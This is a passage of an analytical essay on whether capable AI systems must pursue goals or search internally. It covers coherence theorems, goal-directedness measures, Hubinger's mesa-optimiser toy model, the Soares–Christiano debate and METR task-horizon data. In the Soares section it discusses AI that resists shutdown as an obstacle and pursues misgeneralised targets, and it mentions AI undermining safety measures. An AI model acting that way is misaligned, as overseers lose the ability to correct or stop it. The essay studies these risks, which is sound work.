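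They were concerned with an AI that tries to learn what humans want, and they conclude that it would need assumptions about what counts as a bias, and that it couldn't get these from observation. The pairs all give the same policy, so if we only want to predict a system whose whole policy we know, it doesn't matter which one we choose. It matters when we have seen only some of the behaviour, or when the planner might change. The key collector may want keys and be good at getting them, or it may want open chests and overrate keys as a means of opening them. More training or a better planner might correct the second agent's mistake, but would only make the first more efficient at collecting keys. Barnett's choice between saying that the lander has a wrong belief and saying that it has a wrong goal is a similar problem.

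### Coherence arguments

Another argument that competent systems optimise something is based on consistency. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. It starts with an apple. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. Someone could repeat these trades until the agent runs out of money.

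Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives the general form. An agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, which means that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The theorem people usually have in mind is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, then we can assign a utility u to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

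$$U(L)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here the gamble L gives outcome x_i with probability p_i. The argument then goes that a highly capable agent will avoid being exploitable, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

Shah objects to the last step. If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, we can give a history utility 1 if the agent does what its policy prescribes throughout it, and 0 otherwise. This is R_π applied to whole histories. A robot that only twitches then maximises expected utility perfectly, but hardly anybody would call it goal-directed. The fruit trader's choices are also coherent if it likes histories with plenty of swapping. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to buying flights. You pay an airline and end up back at home, but you don't feel exploited, because you cared about the trip.

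So what the theorem rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is only which fruit the agent is holding, the trader is inconsistent, but if it is a whole history, no observable sequence of choices is inconsistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

Critics have mostly accepted the logic and disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Another objection is that training would never leave an agent with a preference for going round in circles, because training usually scores agents on how things turn out. That is a decent reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but it relies on a fact about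 training as well as on coherence. Shah does think that people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and denies only that a theorem about consistent preferences shows this.

Grace defends the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes does worse by its own standards when its preferences conflict, so it has a reason to make them consistent. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no conflicting preferences to resolve.

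Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step. The theorems people cite prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that an agent violating the axioms will follow a dominated strategy. That claim needs a separate argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness, the axiom that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

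Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because then it would prefer A+ to B. The agent could swap A+ for B and later swap B for A, leaving it with something worse than it had. It can avoid this by following a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+, it will refuse to swap B for A. With this rule, the agent never ends up worse off by its own preferences, even though it has no utility function over A+, A and B.

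One could reply that after the first swap this agent acts as if it preferred B to A, so its behaviour looks more complete than its preferences are. One could also build a utility function over histories for it, as for anything else. Thornley's argument therefore matters when we have fixed a sensible list of outcomes, and Shah's when we haven't. We have no proof in either case that competent agents have goals.

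### Agents and devices

To get a claim that could be false, we need another kind of description for the objective to compete with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply one. A device description states what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system acts optimally for it apart from some rate of error. The observer starts with even odds and updates on what the system does:

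$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. M_g is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the agent descriptions the observer considers, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and M_d is the same average for device descriptions. The trivial objective gains little under this scheme because there is a different R_π for every policy, and if the observer includes them all, each must start with a tiny weight.

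Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that the experimenter steers around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could see only what was in front of it and remember its last move. Described as an agent, it could have any one of the four balloons as its goal. The numbers below are negative log-likelihoods of the triangle's movements under each kind of description, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

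| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (0.92) |

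The triangle is better described as following the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" than as wanting to avoid walls, because the rule predicts its path very well and no goal on the list does. The trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, even though it is inefficient, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple rule would rarely get there.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation, but it doesn't test for a mesa-optimiser. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without its usual tree search. They consider the network purely reactive but still very natural to describe in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is short and the list of its weights is enormous.

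There is also a technical reason not to treat the line between agents and devices as sharp. If we allow every computable rule as a device and weight each by the length of its program, some devices will contain a planner. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that planner to the description, however complicated the agent's behaviour becomes. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well, which gives such devices less weight.

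### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a rule. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function U than by guessing uniformly at random. Since a system can pursue a goal without being very good at it, they first construct a set of model policies, Π_U, that covers every level of competence. For each expected utility that a policy could achieve, Π_U contains the most random policy that achieves it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the score of whichever member of Π_U predicts the real policy π best:

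$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

D ranges over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

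A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0 for every utility function, and every system scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Multiplying the utility by a constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoider a negative score instead.

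They exclude the trivial objective by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

### A thermostat and a route planner

Suppose we watch a thermostat for 20 readings. It switches the heating on for all 10 that are too cold and off for all 10 that are too warm. We also watch a route planner guide a car through 20 different junctions, each with three exits. At every junction, it picks the only exit on the shortest route to the station.

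First take the comparison between agents and devices, with the formulas from Orseau and colleagues' experiment:

1. The thermostat as a device has two situations to respond to. Before we see anything, the probability that it will do the same particular thing on all 10 occasions is 1/11, allowing for every possible degree of reliability. For both situations this gives 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121.
2. For the thermostat as an agent, let the possible goals be a steady temperature, as much heat as possible and as little heat as possible. The first fits all 20 actions, which has a probability of 1/21, and the other two fit so badly that we can ignore them. With a weight of one third for each goal, this gives 1/63.
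3. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then (1/63) / (1/63 + 1/121), or about 0.66.
4. The route planner as a device needs a stored exit for each junction. It visits every junction only once, so nothing it does at one helps to predict the next, and the probability is (1/3)^20, or about 3 in 10 billion.
5. As an agent, the planner could be heading for any of, say, 100 destinations. The station fits all 20 choices, which gives 1/100 × 1/21, or 1 in 2,100.
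6. The odds that the planner is an agent are therefore about 1.7 million to one.

The result for the thermostat is sensitive to how many goals we consider. With ten possible goals instead of three, the probability that the thermostat is an agent would have been 0.37. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place it "on the knife edge" between the two descriptions, because "if it's cold, heat" and "keep the temperature steady" are about equally simple. A different list of goals would hardly affect the result for the planner, although a clever rule such as "take the exit that points most nearly north" could narrow the gap between the two descriptions if it fit the planner's behaviour.

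With MEG, the thermostat no longer looks like a borderline case. Measured against the goal of a steady temperature, it chooses correctly between two options at every reading, so it scores log 2, or 0.69, per reading and 13.9 in all. The planner scores log 3, or 1.10, per junction and 22.0 in all. Both scores are the maximum for their problem, and the planner's is higher only because it has more exits to choose from. Measured against the goal of as much heat as possible, the thermostat scores 0, because it turns the heating on exactly half the time.

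The two methods give different results for the thermostat because one compares the goal with a simple rule and the other compares it with random choice, which is much easier to beat. By both methods, though, assuming that the planner has a goal helps a great deal in predicting its behaviour.

Neither calculation depends on how the planner works. We could replace it with a huge table that stores the right exit for every junction and destination, and every number above would stay the same. The observer has to work out the shortest route to apply either method, but the planner doesn't have to.

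### Whose goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their odd cases, the mouse's cheese is replaced with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Every move is then optimal, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole. They accept that MEG may handle this, depending on how we set it up, and in the simplest set-up it does. If every move leads to the same utility, the only policy in Π_U is uniformly random, so the mouse scores 0.

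Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or just to have it. The same behaviour usually fits several of these goals.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the difficulty. They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and varied the number of goal squares from one to four. Adding squares made the goal easier, so more policies would have done well by luck, and the optimal policy scored lower on goal-directedness towards the reward it was optimal for. But when they used the method to find the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly goal-directed towards those squares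 alone, a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that these methods will work when several agents respond to each other. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on its model of the other, and calculating that move quickly becomes intractable.

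They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, and Orseau and colleagues say much the same when they call their probability subjective. Such scores are still worth using, because once we have fixed the goals and rules to be compared, which of them predicts the behaviour better is a matter of fact. No sensible choice of goals and rules will lead us to classify the route planner as a wall-follower. But we can't get the system's one true goal from a score.

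The scores also apply only to the situations in which they were measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in one set of situations only because it correlates with the real goal, which is the same problem as with the red doors.

### Recovering from disturbances

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a definition that doesn't mention utility functions. An optimising system is one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction. If φ_t(x) is the state that the system reaches after time t from the starting state x, B is the basin and T is the target set, the idea is roughly:

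$$\varphi_t(x)\to T\ \text{ for all } x\in B,\ \text{ even after disturbances that leave the system within } B$$

A heated room with a thermostat is an optimising system, because if you open a window for a minute, the temperature will return to the set level. A capped bottle of water is not one, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle.

The definition applies to a whole system, including its surroundings. The thermostat alone has no room temperature to restore, and an accounting program tends towards correct accounts only together with its user. Flint therefore adds further questions, such as whether we can separate the optimising part from the part it acts on, and whether a small change would make the system head for a different target. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl meets the basic definition but does badly on both questions. A thermostat does better, because turning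 its dial changes the target.

A planner that prints a route once, before the journey, doesn't produce an optimising system on its own, because if the driver misses an exit, the remaining instructions will lead somewhere else. A planner that recalculates after each wrong turn does produce one, provided that the driver follows its directions. So a device that does no search can satisfy Flint's definition even when one that searches doesn't.

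In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski draws a distinction that explains this. Selection means trying or evaluating many candidates and keeping the best, with no penalty for trying bad ones. Gradient descent does this with settings of the weights, and the planner does it with routes. Control means steering a single course of events as it unfolds, with no chance to go back and try something else. The thermostat does this, and so does a guided missile. Both selection and control can be called optimisation in some sense, but the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection.

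Selection and control often occur together. The planner that recalculates uses selection for control, because it compares routes to decide what the car should do next. Control can also be a way of performing selection, as when evolution finds a well-adapted organism through a long series of small adjustments, each responding to the present situation.

Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks and proposed the term "mesa-controller" for a network that has learned to steer. A commenter asked what would not count as a mesa-controller, and whether the term meant anything more than "competent policy". One suggestion was to exclude myopic systems, which answer the current question without regard to what happens afterwards, but it was still unclear which kind of myopia should count.

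### What competence implies

That commenter's question suggests the best answer to the heading's question. Suppose we name an outcome in advance, such as arriving at the station, and call a system competent if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite disturbances. Then every competent system, together with its surroundings, is an optimising system in Flint's sense. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it isn't empty in the way that R_π is. We can be wrong about whether a particular system is competent, and if we are right that a car is, we can predict that it will still arrive after missing its exit.

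Stronger claims are more informative but not true in general. A simple rule predicts some competent systems at least as well as a goal does. The triangle that follows walls is one such system, and the thermostat may be another. Some competence doesn't involve steering. An image classifier may label nearly every picture correctly, but it does nothing to bring about a state of the world, and it doesn't make up for a mistake on one picture when it labels the next.

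Even where the modest claim holds, it covers only disturbances like those we have tested, and we can't infer from it whether anything inside the system compares alternatives. The thermostat, the planner that recalculates and the table of stored exits are all competent in this sense. For a large city, though, the table would need an entry for every pair of junction and destination, and a network with a limited number of weights might have to find another way to get the car to the station.

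## Do varied or long tasks force a system to optimise?

For a city with 10,000 junctions, the table of stored exits would need 100 million entries. A map of the same city, with three exits at each junction, needs only 30,000 entries and a short program that searches the map for a route. Much of the case for expecting mesa-optimisers rests on comparisons like this. As tasks become more varied, storing a response to each situation takes more space, and a program that works out responses as needed starts to look more compact. Some researchers make a similar argument about long tasks, because nobody can store a response to everything that might go wrong during a year's work.

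### Optimising in training or at run time

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimisation. They measure it in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. If only one of 1,024 possible policies is good enough, finding it takes ten halvings, or 10 bits.

Training can do this work in advance by selecting finely tuned heuristics, or it can select a model that searches and so does much of the work itself in each new situation. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tuned heuristics suited many models of their time, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. The exceptions were chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written. An ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have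 to learn something similar.

Search has an advantage when situations vary a lot. A model that searches needs to find a good action only for its current situation. Without search, training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the model might encounter. If most situations are new, a model that searches can also adapt to each one immediately, whereas a model that relies on heuristics can only be corrected afterwards by training.

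### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model of how training would divide its effort. It uses four quantities:

- N is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimisation that training applies, in bits. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits of optimisation that the trained model does for itself, at run time, in each instance.
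- f(x) is the number of bits that training has to spend to produce a model capable of x.

Once training has paid for the ability to search, it has P − f(x) bits left for tuning heuristics. It has to share these among N instances, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The model doesn't have to share out its own search, because it can direct all of it at the instance in front of it, so search adds x every time. The value of x that gives each instance the most optimisation in total is:

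$$x^*=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{x}\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad \text{subject to } P-f(x)\ge 0$$

The condition on the right means that training can't spend more than it has.

One more bit of run-time search gives every instance one more bit of optimisation, but it also uses up about f′(x) bits of training, where f′(x) is the slope of f. This reduces the tuning each instance receives by f′(x)/N bits, so more search helps as long as f′(x) is less than N.

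Suppose, for illustration, that P = 100 and f(x) = x², so each further bit of search takes more of P than the last. The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10, which uses all of P.

| Instances (N) | Search at run time (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Share from search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 2% | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 40% | 10 |
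| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 5 |

With two instances, search hardly matters, because heuristics alone would give each one 50 bits. With 20 instances, search doubles what each one gets but leaves nothing for tuning. The totals also fall as variety grows. Search limits this loss, but a varied environment is still harder than a narrow one.

The result depends heavily on f. If each bit of search took 10 bits of optimisation from training, so that f(x) = 10x, training would use no search below N = 10 and would put all its optimisation into search above it. Nobody knows what f looks like for a real network. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. They call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It supports only the general expectation that variety favours search, and doesn't show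 how much variety is enough.

### When one heuristic serves many instances

The toy model's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. Barnett's key collector could train on thousands of different mazes, but "go to the nearest key" works in nearly all of them, so in the toy model they are close to a single instance.

More generally, if each heuristic serves k instances, training only has to divide its tuning among N/k groups. In the earlier environment with 20 instances, search supplied everything. If the same 20 instances come in pairs that share a heuristic, the effective N is 10 and the share from search drops to 40%. If they come in two groups of ten, the effective N is 2 and the share drops to 2%.

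Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that N is "somewhat vague". One environment might have fixed broad features but completely random details, and another might contain two distinct families of broadly similar instances. It isn't clear which has the larger N. This makes the model hard to test, because if a network in an apparently varied environment did not search, a defender could say that the effective N must have been small.

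A system that uses shared heuristics can still search. A chess program, for example, can use the same heuristic to evaluate a vast number of positions without looking ahead, then use those evaluations to decide which moves are worth searching. This makes its search more effective.

### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues give another argument for why training might produce search, and this one doesn't require much variety in the tasks. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a very compact way of producing complicated behaviour. Suppose the task is to output a path through one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, whereas a general method for finding paths is fairly short. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a model that can solve any maze, even though the model was trained on only one.

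Optimising works best when the details vary but the task keeps the same overall structure, as in chess or Go, where guided tree search does well from almost any position. A classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from optimising, since noise has no structure to exploit.

Tasks that involve people may also favour search. People often plan, so a model that predicts their behaviour may need to represent planning, and it could then use the same machinery to make its own plans. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could happen even when the task isn't to predict people, as long as people produced the training data. They wrote this before language models became the main kind of AI system, but it applies especially well to them.

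### Short programs can be slow

Critics of the compression argument reply that a short program may need a lot of computation. For example, you could sort a pack of cards by shuffling it repeatedly until it came out in order. The instructions fit on one line, but following them would take far longer than the age of the universe. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than computer time.

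Gradient descent works under different constraints. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, perhaps 50, though it may do 100 million multiplications in each. It also has a fixed number of weights, and a long description is hardly penalised as long as it fits into them. Any step the network uses to generate and reject candidates could have been used to compute a better first answer. On this view, gradient descent doesn't particularly select for inner search and may well produce a large bundle of heuristics instead.

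The critics point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, which plays at a very high level and probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Defenders of the compression argument answer that a set of heuristics could invent a steam engine only through a very long process of trial and error, whereas people invented it without generations of selection for better engineers. The critics think people managed this more because culture lets them accumulate knowledge over centuries than because individuals search well.

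Part of this dispute is about the word "search". The defenders usually mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, while the critics mean a method that evaluates many candidates. Gaussian elimination, a standard procedure for solving linear equations, takes in any problem of its kind and computes the answer without trying candidates. People are somewhere in between, since someone working on a difficult problem may consider only a few dozen solutions and spend most of the time on subproblems and analogies.

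The 2019 definition requires a model to search through possibilities, so Gaussian elimination doesn't satisfy it. A network could therefore be a very good general problem-solver without being a mesa-optimiser. The compression argument is a decent reason to expect general methods, but a weaker reason to expect methods that compare candidates.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They expected a bias towards short descriptions to favour mesa-optimisers, and a penalty on running time to disfavour them because it favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. They also speculated that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. Evolution was under more pressure to compress than deep learning is, because it had to specify the brain indirectly through DNA, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

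### Can training get there?

Even if a searching model would score best, training may not reach it. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it needs a path along which nearly every step helps. Part of a search algorithm may not help at all. For example, a game-playing network that has learned to list possible moves but not to evaluate them plays no better than before.

We can represent this in the toy model by supposing that any search at all uses 50 bits of the training budget on top of x². At N = 10, a model with search can then achieve at most 7.5 bits per instance, compared with 10 from heuristics alone. Search does better only above about N = 14, where it immediately takes up the whole budget. Even then, gradient descent might fail to reach search, because it would have to spend the 50 bits before getting any benefit. Larger networks should make search easier to reach, since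 they can represent more algorithms and so offer more paths to it.

Limited run time caps x. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates gives 10 bits of optimisation, but a model that evaluates candidates one by one must evaluate all of them. If it has time to compare only four, x can't exceed 2. At N = 20, with the original requirement of x² bits, search would then supply 2 of the 6.8 bits, or 29%, instead of 100%.

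Hubinger and colleagues expected this limit to matter less for models that can store intermediate results and return to them, such as recurrent networks, which pass information from one time step to the next. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer do something similar. What they write becomes input for the next step, so they can carry out far more steps in sequence than they have layers.

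Language models can also do a good deal without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any. The testers estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks were nearly too easy for Astra to allow a confident estimate. The same project's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A fixed number of steps evidently allows a lot of useful computation, though a score can't show whether Astra used those steps to search.

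### General agents and world models

A planner needs some way to predict what its actions will lead to, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in any sufficiently general agent. The paper defines a world model as the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. Its theorem applies to agents that receive goals as input and achieve a wide range of them, some with many steps, almost as reliably as the best possible agent would. If such an agent can observe the state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate world model. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

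The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 10 presses: that the door opens at most 6 times, or that it opens more than 6 times. A capable agent goes for "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success.
2. Change the number from 6 to 7. The agent now goes for "at most 7", which has a 62% chance.
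3. It switched between 6 and 7 out of 10, so it chooses as if the probability were about 0.7. With more presses, the estimate becomes more precise.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that can only achieve goals one step ahead. You can't offer them the long sequences the proof relies on, and they may choose well without containing enough information to reconstruct the probabilities.

An agent can have a world model without having a fixed objective. The agent in the theorem gets its goal from whoever is asking, and the same knowledge about the button is equally useful for "at most 6" and "more than 6". The theorem doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it would keep an old goal after receiving a new one.

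The theorem doesn't show that the agent searches either. A table listing the best action for every state and goal would also contain a world model in this sense, because anyone could reconstruct the probabilities from its entries. But no practical network could store a table that large. A network that does as well with far fewer weights presumably has the world model in a more compact form that it could use to plan. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

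### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) extended the argument from varied tasks to long ones. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Language models didn't seem to want anything, so people had been asking when those who expected AI systems to become agents would change their minds. Soares replied that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

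Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside it. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares's definition is very close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, except that Soares attributes the target to the AI and Flint attributes it to the system together with its surroundings.

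Long tasks require this kind of behaviour because plans go wrong. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle wouldn't finish, so one that does finish has to keep returning to the same target. Soares had explained in an earlier comment why it couldn't just follow a complete plan. For a research project with 30 experiments, each with three possible results, the plan would have to cover about 206 trillion sequences of results. Many of them would require ideas that a scientist would have only after seeing the data. It is much easier to have a reasoner that responds to the results as they come in. Soares calls reasoners a way of compressing plans, so this is a version of the 2019 argument about mazes, applied to events instead of places.

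So far the argument is nearly true by definition, as Soares says himself. He then makes two claims that could easily be false:

- The target that a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Soares expects a tangle of things that correlated with the intended goal in training, as happened with humans and genetic fitness.
- Skill at getting round obstacles will extend to the people in charge. If they try to shut the system down, that is one more obstacle.

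The case for risk depends on these claims, and Soares says that he offers even less argument for the one about targets than for the link between long tasks and wanting. A later review of the post rated it poorly for this reason. The reviewer agreed that an AI can't run a company well without trying hard to achieve long-term goals, but argued that it could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when it conflicts with those goals. The reviewer added that people could keep humans in the loop instead of building fully autonomous systems.

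A commenter accepted the argument for tasks that outside events keep disrupting, but doubted it for design work. Designing something complicated can take years without any opponent or accident to respond to. Early choices often turn out not to fit later ones, but the designer can deal with those problems on paper. Length alone may therefore matter less than how often something unexpected happens during the task.

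### Does a planner need goals of its own?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Soares had conflated different senses of wanting. A system that is very good at answering "which action would lead to the most X?" will propose good strategies for X and revise them when they run into problems, so it satisfies Soares's definition. But if you then ask it about Y, it may plan just as well for Y and show no further interest in X. You can control what such a system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that, and on a system undermining tests and safety measures to pursue a goal it already has.

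By Soares's definition, the route planner that recalculates wants to reach the station, at least within the junctions on its map. This kind of wanting shouldn't worry the driver, because the planner will change its destination as soon as the driver enters another address.

Christiano expected more capable systems to want things. He thought a system that gets high reward in many different contexts was particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that had consistently accompanied it in training. In his view, this tendency grows with competence in general and isn't specially tied to long tasks. He asked Soares to name a task that AI systems wouldn't be able to do before they had wants of their own, and thought people on Soares's side should already have changed their minds somewhat.

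Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, asked why you couldn't query a reasoner for a good action at each point instead of a complete plan. He gave an example of training that might produce long-term results without long-term wants. An AI is given an objective to achieve over six months, and every hour a person rates how useful its work looks for that objective. This feedback rewards actions that a reviewer will approve of now, so the AI may learn to want a good hourly rating without particularly caring about the outcome after six months. Greenblatt compared such a system to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term.

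Training on short periods is also faster, because nobody has to wait six months for a score. It may produce worse results, since a reviewer will miss actions whose value only becomes clear later, but Greenblatt was unsure how much worse. His reassurance applied to agents like the language-model agents of 2023, in which much of the persistence came from software that people had written around the model to prompt it to plan, act and check its work. He thought this protection would disappear if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning instead.

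Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written a series of posts about agency in AI, defended Soares. He accepted that a system which wants what its prompt tells it to want could be very safe, but said it would still want things, and Soares's title was about wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". Kokotajlo considered wanting a matter of degree. A language model with a suitable prompt and software that keeps it running already had some of it, and later systems would have more. He proposed to settle first whether long tasks go with wanting, and only then whether people can see and control what a system wants. His hopes for control depended on keeping a model's written reasoning an accurate account of what it is doing, which he expected to get harder with more reinforcement learning.

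Kokotajlo's defence makes Soares's claim easier to accept by making it weaker. If any wants count, including those a user can replace by writing a sentence, then Christiano has no reason to deny the claim, but it also gives little reason to worry. Soares wanted to show that a system would end up pursuing neither its trained goal nor its instructions, and for that he needs his claim about targets.

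Being able to choose the goal doesn't remove every danger either. In an email exchange and conversation with Shah in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argued that an AI able to do world-changing work is dangerous because the work itself is powerful, however the AI does it. On this view, a system that only states plans doesn't help much, because a plan powerful enough to change the world could also do enormous harm when people carry it out. Shah agreed that the planning itself was a major worry. But he thought harmful plans would have to be so complicated that the people following them wouldn't notice where they led, and that this provided some safety at moderate levels of ability.

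Shah also expected heuristics to become "less and less shallow" until they produced the kind of plans that Yudkowsky meant. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change from a collection of heuristics to something that really plans. If Shah is right, there may be no single point at which a network becomes an optimiser, and Soares's correlation would appear gradually as tasks get longer.

### How long are the tasks now?

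METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, by how long they take a skilled person. It then fits a curve of how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

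OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

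These are the kind of tasks Soares's argument is about. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. A model that completes such a task has to recover from setbacks and keep to its target. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be split among 1,000 people.

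In November 2026 METR updated its measurements again. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

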